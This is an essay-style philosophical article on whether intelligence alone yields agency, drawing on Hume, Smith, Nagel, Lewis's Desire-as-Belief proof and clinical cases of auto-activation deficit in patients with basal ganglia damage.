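# Whether intelligence alone yields agency: motivation, emotion and the limits of artificial systems

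## What do intelligence, motivation, emotion and agency mean?

Whether intelligence alone yields agency is a question in the philosophy of mind and the theory of artificial intelligence. A system that is very good at solving problems may already act for purposes of its own, or it may need something more to do so, such as desires, emotions or a living body to maintain. Philosophers have argued over parts of this question for centuries, mostly with people in mind. It now arises for machines as well, because computers can play chess, write software and hold conversations.

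The two sides of the debate over machine agency often start from different assumptions, and they disagree partly about machines and partly about words. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), describes one camp that treats talk of AI "doing things" as a figure of speech, like saying that a volcano destroyed a village or a detergent cleaned a stain. The field's classic textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, instead assumes that AI systems are agents, without defending the assumption.

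### The terms

Intelligence is the capacity to solve problems and reach goals across many situations, whoever set the goals. *Philosophy of AI* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, takes up a similar classical definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The chapter gives the example of animals facing a pane of glass. A fly trying to reach the light bumps into the glass repeatedly. A cobra registers an obstacle and tries to avoid it, a cat may remember the obstacle from last time, a chimpanzee may realise that a stone would break the glass, and a human may find the key. The range of means grows from fly to human, but nothing in the example suggests that the fly is any less driven.

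Motivation is whatever starts, directs and sustains behaviour or thought towards a goal, such as hunger or ambition. Desire is a narrower notion, which philosophers usually explain by contrast with belief. A belief should change to match the world, whereas a desire calls for the world to change to match it. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on desire, report that most philosophers since Hume have treated desire as essentially a push towards action. They call this view a dogma and contrast it with an older one, traceable to Aristotle, on which to desire something is to see it as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) shows why the matter is hard to settle. Nora, who wants tea, will tend to make some, but she will also find the thought of tea pleasant, keep thinking about it and judge tea a good idea. Theories of desire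 differ over which of these effects is essential. The most widely held theory picks the tendency to act, and so defines a desire as a state that disposes its holder to make the world fit it.

An emotion is a short-lived response to something that matters to the system, and it changes attention, bodily state and readiness to act. It involves evaluating what a situation means for one's goals or needs, which psychologists call appraisal. For example, a dog that hears thunder pricks up its ears, trembles and heads for the space under the table. A desire, by contrast, can last for years without any such response.

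Agency is the capacity to act for goals that are in some sense the system's own. Philosophers disagree mainly about what it takes for a goal to be the system's own.

A system can have one of these without another. A thermostat contains something that starts and stops behaviour towards a goal, so in the broadest sense it has motivation. It even works like homeostasis, the process by which an animal keeps its temperature or blood sugar near the values it needs to survive. But it does one thing in one kind of situation, which is hardly intelligence. The householder chooses the temperature it maintains, and it has nothing at stake if the room freezes.

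A chess program can defeat grandmasters, though its skill is confined to one game. It works out many smaller goals on the way to checkmate, but its programmers chose checkmate as the final goal, and it feels no alarm when its queen is in danger. A dog cannot play chess, but it gets hungry without anyone having given it the goal of eating. It also begs, takes fright and brings its lead to the door unprompted.

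A person has intelligence, motivation, emotion and agency, and can also wish to be rid of a desire, as many smokers do. But even in one person, these terms describe different things. Wong contrasts someone raising a hand in greeting with a hand rising because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain. The person is equally intelligent in both cases but acts only in the first.

### Three readings of "intelligence yields agency"

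The claim that intelligence alone yields agency is trivially true under some definitions. Russell and Norvig, as Wong quotes them, define AI as the study of agents, meaning systems that perceive their surroundings and act according to some function of what they have perceived so far. The classical definition of intelligence also mentions an agent. Anything intelligent is then an agent by definition, but so is a thermostat, which reads a temperature and switches a boiler. The industry's term "AI agent" is no more informative on this point. It refers to a language model (a neural network trained to continue text, and usually trained further to follow instructions) that takes many steps with tools towards a task. The term leaves open whose goals the model pursues.

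Intelligence arguably cannot work without goals. Solving a problem means preferring some outcomes to others, and a reasoner with no goal would have no reason to follow one line of thought over another. *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, by a cognitive scientist who writes as luccogzest, makes a similar argument. An agent with little time, limited knowledge and several competing motives must plan, set priorities and interrupt itself when something more urgent turns up. It needs intelligence to do these things, so on this view agency explains intelligence rather than the other way round. If that is right, there may be no such thing as "intelligence alone", because any intelligent system would already have a motive.

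The distinction luccogzest draws between top-level and derived goals reveals a gap in the argument. Someone planning a trip to visit a loved one derives the goals of buying a ticket and packing a bag, but the wish to visit comes from elsewhere in the traveller's make-up. Many AI systems can derive such goals from a task they are given. A proof that intelligence needs goals would therefore not show that it needs goals of its own.

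The last reading is that training a system to be intelligent causes it to acquire goals as a by-product. Engineers often train a system with a reward signal, a number that the system receives after acting and that the training procedure uses to adjust its behaviour. If systems that keep an aim across many steps score better, training would favour them, and might produce a system that keeps pursuing an aim no one chose, even in new surroundings. This hypothesis could be true of some training methods and false of others, so settling it requires experiments on trained systems, not analysis of the word "intelligence".

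All of these differ from the converse claim, that agency requires intelligence. Wong reports an objection of this converse kind to artificial agency. Drawing on John Searle, it holds that agents act for reasons, that having reasons requires understanding, and that machines have no understanding. Someone could accept every step and still think that a machine with perfect understanding might want nothing.

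### What makes something an agent

Much contemporary philosophy of action starts from Donald Davidson's work of the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an event is an action if it is intentional under some description, and it is intentional if suitable mental states of the agent cause it in the right way. In Davidson's early version, those states are a desire for a goal and a belief about how to achieve it. For example, someone wants light in the room and believes that flipping the switch will provide it, and this desire and belief together cause the person to flip it. If the light alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is also something the person did, though not intentionally.

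The words "in the right way" are meant to exclude cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on his rope. He forms the intention to loosen his grip, and this unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His intention has caused the movement that would carry it out, but he has not performed an action. Explaining in general terms what goes wrong in such cases has been the most persistent problem for the account.

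Whether a machine could meet this standard depends on what it takes to have a desire. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, notes that an account of this type defines desire by how it works with belief to produce action, not by any particular feeling. A state in a computer might play that role. Most defenders of the account are realists, however, and require inner states that really represent the goal and the means. Davidson himself thought that only creatures with language have such states, which rules out the dog. Others are more willing to attribute them to animals, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, behaviour plausibly explained by desires can sometimes be explained equally well by drives, which are simpler mechanisms that need not represent anything.

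Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to credit a system with beliefs and desires when doing so predicts its behaviour successfully, and he requires no special inner states. This approach is called the intentional stance. Someone playing against the chess program can usefully suppose that it wants to protect its king and believes that the knight threatens it. Working out its next move line by line from the code would take longer than the game. By Dennett's standard the program is an agent, at least when it plays chess. The stance adds very little for the thermostat, since anyone who knows the wiring can predict its behaviour just as well without it.

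Wong sees two methods of inquiry behind such disagreements. A behavioural approach relies only on conduct, as a field biologist must with a new species, while an architectural approach, like physiology, looks for the mechanisms that make action possible. The behavioural approach is much easier to apply to machines, and it makes intelligence and agency likely to occur together, because the behaviour of capable systems tends to be best predicted from their goals. Its weakness is that a system's behaviour would be the same whether its goal was its own or supplied by someone else. An observer would have to see whether the system keeps acting when nobody supplies a task, as a dog does.

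Stricter standards try to explain what makes a goal the agent's own. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents because they care which of their desires move them. They form second-order desires (desires about desires) and can identify with a motive or fail to. David Velleman thought this revealed a gap in the belief-desire account. If people can disown any of the motives that move them, he argued, those motives cannot add up to the person's own involvement. His solution was a desire to act in accordance with reasons, which he thought the agent cannot disown. Michael Bratman instead proposed "self-governing policies", which are standing commitments about which desires to treat as reasons. Alfred Mele replied that someone who acts on a disowned craving still acts, only defectively, and that the belief-desire account was never meant to describe human action at its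 best.

Mele seems right about action, but his reply does not explain what makes a goal one's own. Frankfurt's answer is that the agent endorses it. For luccogzest, a top-level goal must originate in the system's own motivational machinery, and a biological school looks for goals that serve the system's continued existence. The dog endorses nothing in Frankfurt's sense but does well on origin and survival, while the chess program does badly on all three tests. Origin is hard to use as a test, though, because people's first desires came from evolution and upbringing, and nobody chose them. An outside source alone therefore cannot disqualify a goal.

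### The Weather Watchers

All these standards tie wanting to doing fairly closely. Galen Strawson tried to separate the two in *Mental Reality* (1994), which takes the main candidates for mental phenomena to be "in the head" and sets bodily behaviour aside. His Weather Watchers show what a mind might look like if that view were taken to the limit. Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes a passage describing them as sentient, intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground all over a planet and "profoundly interested in the local weather". They have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they conceive of an objective world in space, but they have no physiology for behaviour and not even a disposition to behave.

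If such creatures are possible, a desire cannot be a disposition to act. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley thinks the story shows this, but he finds little argument for Strawson's positive proposal, which ties wanting to pleasure and displeasure. The possibility of such creatures would also mean that a being could have intelligence and any number of desires and emotions and still not do anything in the world.

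Atheist Ethicist discusses a 2017 paper in which Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker deny that the Weather Watchers have desires. They hold that someone desires something only if there is at least one type of act they do not think useless for bringing it about, and the Weather Watchers have no such act. Another objection is that the Weather Watchers do have dispositions to act, since they would act if they had limbs. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan 2007) reports Strawson's reply that the conditions that trigger a disposition cannot include turning the thing that has it into an agent. Otherwise, Milligan adds, a pile of the chemicals that make up his body would be disposed to applaud at the opera, provided something organised them into him.

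Milligan also gives more familiar examples. People want the sun to shine on some remote date, or want a friend's theory about a distant planet to be true for the friend's sake, but have no idea of anything they could do about it. These cases are decent evidence that a person can have a particular desire without a disposition to act on it. They are weaker evidence that a creature with no dispositions to act could have desires, because the people in them regularly act on their other desires.

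If Döring and Eker are right, the Weather Watchers think without wanting, but they still do not act. So whichever side is right about desire, the example shows that intelligence can exist without outward action, provided the Weather Watchers are intelligent. That condition matters because, if intelligence means achieving goals in many environments, a being that never changes anything around it can show intelligence only in its thinking, for instance by forecasting well. Forecasting may itself be an action. Milligan notes that Strawson is concerned with overt, public behaviour, which excludes mental arithmetic. Mele argues that deciding can be an action because the agent intends to settle a question, and a Weather Watcher that sets out to settle whether it will rain tomorrow would seem to qualify. Strawson has elsewhere doubted that thoughts are often actions. If Mele is right, the Weather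 Watchers are agents who act only mentally, and the example shows that agency can exist without outward behaviour, but not that intelligence can exist without agency.

### Limits on performance and limits on agency

Someone who argues that machines lack something may mean that a kind of system cannot carry out some task, which is a limit on performance. They may instead mean that the system does not act for goals of its own, whatever tasks it carries out, which is a limit on agency.

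Showing that a machine is not an agent does not show that it lacks any particular skill. Even if the chess program is not an agent, because its goal came from its programmers and it neither cares about winning nor loses anything by losing, it still beats the grandmaster, and we cannot infer how strong it could become. Inferring a limit on its skill requires a further premise, that nothing can do the task well without goals of its own. That premise is false for chess. It might be true of other work, such as running a household for ten years with no instructions, but anyone who thinks so has to argue it for the task in question. If a machine did that task, it would refute the premise for that task but would not show that the machine was an agent.

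The lack of an intellectual ability also doesn't imply a lack of purposes. Nobody concludes that a dog has no purposes because it cannot play chess.

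## Can reasoning alone move anyone to act?

Whether a machine could understand everything and want nothing depends partly on whether reasoning can produce a motive by itself. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that it cannot. If he was right, intelligence needs something else to lead to action; otherwise, a good enough reasoner might come to want things just by working out what is worth doing.

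### Hume's argument

Hume was attacking the old view that reason and passion compete for control of a person and that reason ought to win. Mattey, in a commentary on the section, traces this view to Plato's *Republic* and the Stoics. Hume used "passion" to mean any desire, aversion or emotion, including mild ones.

Hume distinguishes reasoning about abstract relations between ideas, as in mathematics, from reasoning about causes and effects, which we learn about from experience. Mathematics does not move anyone to act on its own. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know how much he owes, and without some such wish the total would not interest him.

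Hume argued that causal reasoning guides action by showing us what will happen if we act, but cannot motivate action by itself. On his account, the prospect of pleasure or pain makes us want or shun an object, and this feeling then spreads to whatever we think would cause or prevent it. Someone with toothache comes to want a dentist's appointment because they believe the dentist will stop the pain, and they would stop wanting the appointment if they lost that belief. Their motivation comes from their aversion to pain. Someone who cared about neither the cause nor the effect would not care that one leads to the other.

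Hume infers from this that reason cannot resist a passion either. Only an opposing impulse can hold back a passion, and anything able to supply that impulse could also produce an action by itself. This is the reasoning behind his best-known line, that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume's other argument starts from the claim that a belief can be true or false because it represents something. He thought that a passion represents nothing, and that being angry refers to the world no more than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. A passion therefore cannot contradict the truth, so reasoning cannot show that it is mistaken. We can call a passion unreasonable only because of a false belief that comes with it, as when someone fears a thing that does not exist or chooses means that will not work. A person who longs for a fruit because they expect it to taste excellent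 stops longing for it when they learn that it doesn't. If no false belief is involved, Hume says, it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

Hume argues that people mistake a calm passion for reason in the many cases where they seem to overcome their desires by reasoning. Calm passions such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children can guide conduct with little inner disturbance. Reasoning also causes little disturbance, so people confuse the two. On his account, what we call strength of mind is calm passions prevailing over violent ones.

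Hume's first argument is strong against the two kinds of reasoning it considers, but neither is reasoning about what is worth doing. An opponent who thinks we can discover reasons for action, much as we discover causes, will say that Hume left this out. His argument about truth assumes that passions don't represent anything, yet anger is usually about something, such as a neighbour who has cut down a tree. If passions do represent things, Hume's followers need another way to separate them from beliefs.

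### Smith and the direction of fit

In 1957 Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man going round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might be identical. But if the basket does not match the man's list, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if it does not match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. A desire is like the shopping list and a belief is like the detective's record. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit". The distinction lets a Humean accept that desires represent things, just as the shopping list represents groceries, while still holding that desires differ from beliefs.

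In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), Michael Smith gives the standard modern argument that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. A motivating reason is one that could explain what a person does, and anyone who has such a reason has a goal. Having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit. Any such state is a desire, not a belief. So every motivating reason includes a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it.

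Smith explains the metaphor of fit by what beliefs and desires tend to do. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge will tend to lose that belief on opening the door and seeing none. Someone who wants there to be milk in the fridge will tend to keep that desire on seeing none, and it will dispose them to go and buy some. In *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, Law describes the resulting view, that no belief leads to action without a separate desire, as pretty standard in the philosophy of mind.

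The view that reasoning cannot move anyone without a desire can seem true only because its defenders count anything that moves people as a desire. David Lewis discusses a case that raises this suspicion in *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999). Your philosophy department must choose between Neiss, your affable old friend, and Meane, who is neither affable nor a friend but is a slightly better philosopher. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that appointing him would be good, all things considered. A belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis answers that cold desires, like the wish to hire the best candidate, can move people just as warm ones can, like the wish to have Neiss as a colleague.

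If the only evidence for the cold desire is the vote, Lewis has only given a new name to whatever caused the vote. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the same worry about Smith. He answers the objection that hopes and wishes also have the direction of fit of desires by switching to Davidson's broader term "pro-attitude". Smith's appeal to dispositions helps, because a real wish to hire the best candidate would also show up in other conduct, such as reading the applications carefully. But a strong belief that the best candidate ought to get the job might produce the same conduct.

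The most serious gap in Smith's argument concerns a proposal by some of his opponents that a single state can be both belief and desire. *Towards a Procedural Deontology* calls this a "desiderative belief" or "besire". The fridge test counts against such a state only if the belief and the desire have the same content. In that case, the sight of an empty shelf removes the belief but not the desire, so the two seem to be separate states. But suppose someone believes that it would be good to visit a sick friend, and wants to visit. Seeing that the friend has no visitors gives no reason to drop the belief and leaves the desire in place, so one state could pass both halves of the test. Philip Pettit, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a short reply to Smith, complained more generally that Smith's paper neither highlights the central issue between the two sides nor settles it.

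Humeans can respond that people sometimes believe an action would be good without having any motive to do it. A depressed person may believe that a visit would be good and feel no inclination to go, and some patients with brain damage know what they should do but don't do it. However, these cases don't rule out that such a belief can move someone whose mind is working normally.

If Smith is right, a being with only beliefs would keep an accurate record of the world and never try to change it. To act, it would need only a state that persists when the world does not match it and that disposes the being to change the world. The definition does not require this state to be conscious or biological.

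### Can reasoning create a desire?

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), grants that a desire accompanies every intentional action but denies that the desire always explains it. Some desires, such as hunger, come over us. Others are "motivated" desires, which we have for a reason, as when a hungry person finds nothing to eat at home and wants to go shopping. The desire to shop arises from an earlier desire, hunger, but Nagel claims that sometimes a motivated desire has no earlier desire behind it.

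Nagel's main example is prudence. Suppose someone who will move to Italy next year starts learning Italian now, despite having no present taste for grammar. A Humean would say that this person has a standing desire for their own future welfare. Nagel thinks that recognizing next year's need is enough to move them. In his view, people who see themselves as lasting through time treat their future reasons as reasons now, and their desire to study results from this recognition. He argues similarly that people who really regard themselves as one person among others who are equally real will treat other people's needs as reasons to act.

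Humeans reply that this leaves the step from belief to desire unexplained. *A Defence of a Humean View of Motivation* argues that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit, so anyone who thinks beliefs alone can produce a desire has to show how. Humeans who trace each new desire to an earlier desire and a belief avoid this problem, but they have to explain why prudence and morality seem to have an authority that ordinary wants lack.

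But the Humean has a similar step to explain. Someone might want bread and believe that the shop sells it without coming to want to go there. Adding a desire to take the means to one's ends doesn't help, because something would then have to connect that desire to this particular trip. Finlay (2023), in *Motivation to the Means*, reports that rationalists, among them Nagel and Christine Korsgaard, conclude that a faculty of practical reason must make the connection, in response to norms that do not depend on desire. Finlay argues that no connection is missing, because to desire an end is to have motivation towards bringing it about, which means engaging in mental activity aimed at facilitating it. Someone who was not at all inclined to look for bread would not really want it. This is a good answer for the case of means, but it doesn't help with prudence, where the dispute is over whether any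 present desire lies behind the action.

Korsgaard's *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) separates two doubts about reason. The first, about content, is whether it can require anything beyond taking effective means to one's ends. The second, about motivation, is whether it can move anyone to act. Hume's followers often treat the second doubt as independent evidence that morality cannot be a matter of reason, since moral arguments fail to move some people. Korsgaard replies that reasons have to be able to move people only so far as those people are rational. People in a rage or in deep grief ignore obvious means to their own ends, and nobody infers that reason never requires us to take the means. So if an argument fails to move someone, the fault may lie in the person. To find out whether reason requires something, we have to examine the argument for it, and the doubt about motivation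 gives no independent grounds for denying it.

This fits the gap in Hume's first argument, where he decided at the start what reason could do and drew his conclusion about motivation from that. But Korsgaard's reply only keeps open the possibility that reasoning alone can move someone to act. Someone must still produce a requirement of reason that goes beyond means and ends, and philosophers remain deeply divided over whether anyone has.

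A being that only reasons would have nothing to be prudent about if it had no present or future needs. But it could still recognise that a hungry child needs food, and on Nagel's account of altruism, that recognition could be enough to make it act. On Korsgaard's view, a perfectly rational being would do whatever reason requires. But if reason requires only taking the means to one's ends, even a perfectly rational being would do nothing if it had no ends.

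### McDowell on seeing what a situation calls for

In papers of the late 1970s, John McDowell located the motive to act in perception instead of argument. Suppose two guests at a party notice a shy newcomer standing alone, and only one of them goes over to talk. A Humean would say both guests have the same beliefs but only one has the desire to help. McDowell would deny that they see the situation in the same way. The kind guest sees the newcomer's discomfort as something that calls for a response, and seeing it this way is enough to explain what she does. We can add that she wanted to help, but we say so because of how the situation moved her, much as Nagel says about prudence.

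McDowell also thinks that a fully virtuous person does not weigh such a demand against the attractions of staying by the buffet, because at that moment they give her no reason to stay. Someone who helps only after a struggle has therefore not seen the situation quite as she does, even if they do the same thing.

McDowell's theory may rule out counterexamples by definition. If anyone who isn't moved to act has, by definition, failed to see the situation properly, no case could show a person seeing it properly and remaining unmoved. A skilled confidence trickster may read the newcomer's discomfort more accurately than the kind guest does, and predict exactly what would relieve it, because he wants to exploit it. McDowell has to say that the trickster misses something, but it is hard to specify what without mentioning the motivation to help.

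Even if McDowell is right, a being that only reasons may not be moved to act. He holds that people acquire this way of seeing through upbringing, and that no list of neutral facts, however complete, would give it to someone who lacked it. A pure reasoner might know everything about the newcomer's pulse, posture and history and still not see that there was anything to be done. It would need something like a moral education, and the two sides disagree about whether that education would work by giving it new desires.

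### Lewis's proof

Lewis tried to refute one form of the opposing view mathematically. He called it the Desire-as-Belief thesis, and it holds that a rational person desires something exactly as much as they believe it to be good. He tested it against decision theory, which represents a rational person by two functions. One, P, gives the probability that they assign to each proposition, and the other, V, gives the value that they place on its being true. If A is a proposition and Å (pronounced "A-halo") is the proposition that A is good, then the thesis is

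V(A) = P(Å).

This only makes sense if values run from 0 to 1, as probabilities do. Lewis also starts from the simplest case, in which a thing is either good or not.

In decision theory, the value of A is an average over all the ways in which A could come true, weighted by how likely each of them is if A is true. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, writes this as

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × u(w),

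where each w is a complete way the world might be, u(w) is its value to the person, and P(w | A) is its probability given A.

Suppose that the person learns that A is true. The average already covers only cases in which A is true, so the weights and V(A) stay the same. The probability of Å becomes P(Å | A). For the thesis to hold both before and after, P(Å | A) must equal P(Å). Given the other assumptions, the thesis therefore requires A and Å to be independent, so learning that something is the case must never affect how likely it is to be good. Lewis then shows that A and Å cannot remain independent.

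For example, let A be the proposition that the town will build a new bridge, and Å the proposition that a new bridge would be good. A resident gives each a probability of 0.5 and treats them as independent, so all four combinations are equally likely. She values the bridge at 0.5, as the thesis requires. A reliable friend tells her only that at least one of the two propositions is true. This rules out the case in which both are false. Under Bayesian conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning from evidence, the probabilities of the other three cases rise in proportion.

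| Will the town build the bridge? | Would it be good? | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Yes | No | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No | No | 1/4 | 0 |

The bridge would be good in two of the three remaining cases, so P(Å) has risen to 2/3. According to the thesis, V(A), her desire for the bridge, should also have risen to 2/3. But V(A) depends only on the two cases in which the town builds the bridge, and these are still equally likely. V(A) is therefore still 0.5, and the thesis is false in her case.

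The same thing happens with any numbers that give all four combinations some probability. Saying that desire only roughly matches belief doesn't help, because the gap between the two can be large and in either direction, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief*. Lewis concluded that the thesis had to be rejected, because he thought the rules for learning from evidence could not be given up.

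### Replies to Lewis

Several replies keep the mathematics but change the equation. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed that the value of A should equal the probability that A is good given that A is true, so that V(A) = P(Å | A). In the bridge case this is 0.5 both before and after the friend's message, so the contradiction disappears. According to Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Lewis answered that Price's equation was a much stronger thesis than it appeared. In effect, it measures every option by the probability that something objectively good happens if the option comes true. Rational agents with the same evidence and the same starting probabilities would then all want the same things.

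Campbell doubts that Price's view collapses in this way, because each agent might have its own standard of goodness. But the stronger thesis matters more for a being that only reasons, since it would make the being's desires follow from its beliefs and give every such being the same ultimate aim. Lewis called this thesis comparatively simple and unproblematic and did not try to refute it. Campbell supposes that Lewis thought it had no real chance of being true. Lewis may have been right about that, but the proof does not show that he was.

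In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) replaces the probability of goodness with expected goodness, so an option with an even chance of being very good or worthless gets a middling value. This is consistent with decision theory, and Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. One limitation Williams notes is that Broome's version uses beliefs about how good complete outcomes would be, whereas people who think that beliefs motivate usually have in mind more ordinary beliefs, such as that it would be good to give this money to charity.

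Hájek and Pettit instead question the assumption that Å is the same proposition throughout. If "the bridge would be good" means something like "I approve of the bridge", its content depends on the thinker's state of mind. When her probabilities change, the proposition may change too, in a way that keeps the equation true. Lewis foresaw this move and thought it too easy, because one can nearly always find some proposition with the right probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that established theories give good reason to think the proposition changes. On one of them, the right act is the one that would do the most good by the agent's own estimates of what is likely, so what "right" refers to varies with those estimates.

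Their reply preserves a link between belief and desire, but the version about approval gives little support to the idea that reasoning can create a motive. If believing that something is good is just believing that one approves of it, the approval must already exist. The version about rightness is more promising, though it still needs an explanation of why believing that an act would do the most good should move anyone to do it.

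Other critics reject Lewis's assumption, called Invariance, that learning A is true leaves A's value unchanged. In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), Bradley and Stefánsson argue that Invariance conflicts with the usual form of the decision theory Lewis was using. In that theory, a proposition's value measures how welcome the news of it would be, so a good thing loses news value as it becomes more certain. Someone who is almost certain to survive the day, for example, will not be excited to hear that they will. The bridge argument needs a measure of value that does not shift like this.

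Bradley and Stefánsson, however, offer their own counterexample to the simple thesis, in which two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and equally certain about Bob. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one. But probabilities cannot exceed 1, so if desire equals the probability of goodness, your desire to save both can hardly exceed your desire to save Ann. For it to be twice as strong, you would have to be no more than about half sure that saving Ann would be good. With six friends in the water, you could be no more than one-sixth sure that it would be good to save any one of them. This seems a better objection than Lewis's because it needs no assumptions about learning. It applies only to versions of the thesis in which things are simply good or not, and not to those that, like Broome's, allow degrees of goodness.

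The remaining replies are more technical. Williams doubts that a person could learn only the friend's odd message without changing any of their judgements about what is good. Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (1997), suggest measuring desire by what an act would cause rather than by what it is evidence for, which blocks the step from learning A to independence. Williams replies that some common versions of this proposal lead to a similar contradiction. Campbell argues that if the thesis is true, the probability of Å is really the conditional probability of a good state of affairs given A, so A and Å could never diverge as they do in the bridge case. But Lewis had argued in earlier work that no proposition's probability can systematically match a conditional probability in this way. If those results are correct, the thesis fails for a different reason, though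 Campbell regards them as controversial.

The theorem therefore refutes one precise thesis, but only under assumptions that a reasonable person could reject. Even if the thesis were true, it would not refute Hume. As Bradley and Stefánsson stress, the thesis concerns what rational people desire, and Smith himself allows that rationality may require certain beliefs and desires to go together. A Humean can accept the equation and still hold that the desire is separate from the belief and is what moves the person to act.

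### Where a goal could come from

Evidence changes the probabilities in the formula for V(A), but a machine needs u, the value of each complete outcome, before it can start the calculation. On Hume's view, further reasoning could not supply u, so a machine's goal must come from somewhere else, as people's first desires do.

An engineer could be such a source. Hume's argument rules out a machine that reasons its way from complete indifference to its first goal, but not one that is given a goal by its builders and then derives thousands of others by working out causes and effects. By Smith's definition, even the chess program may come close to having a desire, since it keeps working toward checkmate when the position on the board is nothing like one. Hume's argument doesn't show whether such a goal is the machine's own.

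If Nagel or Korsgaard is right, reasoning could also motivate action, but only in a being that responds to reasons as reasons. Intelligence doesn't guarantee this. A system might plan brilliantly yet fail to see anyone's needs as reasons to act, like the confidence trickster. So these philosophers could accept that very capable machines might pursue almost any goal, which is roughly what writers on AI call the orthogonality thesis. They would add that a machine with a terrible goal was making a mistake, whereas Hume would say that the goal was not contrary to reason.

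## What happens to people who keep their intelligence but lose their motivation?

Some people with brain damage can reason about as well as before but do almost nothing unless someone prompts them. Their cases bear on whether intelligence can exist without motivation and, if so, how much it accomplishes.

*Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) describes a loss of spontaneous thought, feeling and behaviour that outside stimulation can completely reverse. Patients typically say their mind is empty when nobody is stimulating them. Other neurologists call the condition athymhormia or loss of psychic self-activation. The damage that causes it usually affects both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select and start actions.

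### Patients who wait to be asked

In *Empty mind*, Baars (2002) retells several of Laplane and Dubois's cases. A busy businessman became almost completely inactive after a wasp sting led to brain damage. He showed no interest in anybody, but he could still play bridge at a high level when someone got him started. He was surprised by his condition but not bored by it. Another patient lay in bed for half an hour with an unlit cigarette in his mouth and, when someone asked what he was doing, said he was waiting for a light. A third kept his hands on a lawn mower for 45 minutes, unable to begin mowing, until his son told him to move.

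Habib's *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (2004) gives fuller histories of two men with small strokes in the caudate nucleus, a part of the basal ganglia. One was a retired police officer who never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without eating. The other was a university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After his strokes, he would sit silently opposite his neurologist until he was asked a question, then answer briefly and appropriately. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been thinking of nothing. He showed no sign of depression in seven years.

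Prompting does not always work, as Habib points out, and when it does the effect soon wears off. Without prompting, patients can come to serious harm. Habib mentions a 19-year-old woman whose parents left her lying under an umbrella on a beach. She stayed where she was after the shade moved, and they came back to find her badly sunburnt.

Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man with a tumour pressing on his basal ganglia who stopped swimming in mid-stroke and sank to the bottom of his pool. He realised he was drowning and knew a few kicks would bring him up, but he did not kick until he saw his daughter diving in to save him. The story rests on what Mr. M remembered afterwards. He had the causal knowledge he needed, but on Hume's account he lacked the aversion to drowning that would have made this knowledge matter to him. The story doesn't refute Hume's opponents, because they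 can say that brain damage stops people responding to reasons they would otherwise respond to, as Korsgaard says rage and grief do.

### How much of the mind survives

*Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) reported normal intellectual capacities in three early patients. But many later patients had executive deficits, meaning trouble with planning, switching between rules or holding back a habitual response. Habib's professor had an intact memory and high general ability, but on a card-sorting test in which the patient must work out unstated rules from the examiner's feedback, he had not found the first rule after 50 attempts. The police officer was moderately impaired on similar tests.

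Two cases that developed in opposite directions count against the idea that these deficits cause the inactivity by leaving patients unable to work out what to do. Habib describes a travelling salesman who became inert after small strokes on both sides of the thalamus, which relays signals from the basal ganglia to the frontal lobes. His memory and abstract reasoning recovered within a year, but his inertia did not improve.

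Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide, after a heroin overdose stopped his heart. Between 15 and 36 months after the overdose, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75 per cent. He started choosing films to watch and going shopping. But he still completed only three categories on a card-sorting test, where healthy people complete about five, and he needed help to plan anything complicated.

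Drive can therefore recover independently of planning and reasoning. Riveros and colleagues attribute this to separate circuits in the lower and upper parts of the basal ganglia. LD's injury was diffuse, so his case is weak evidence about where those circuits lie, but it is better evidence that an executive deficit alone does not explain why patients like him stop acting.

Levy and Dubois distinguish several causes of inactivity in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* (2006). A person's feelings may fail to connect with their behaviour, or the person may be unable to make a plan. In auto-activation deficit, which they consider the most severe form, the person cannot start thoughts or actions on their own. They suggest that the basal ganglia normally amplify the relevant signal so that the frontal cortex can pick it out, and that when damage weakens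 this amplification, the frontal cortex has trouble selecting and starting anything.

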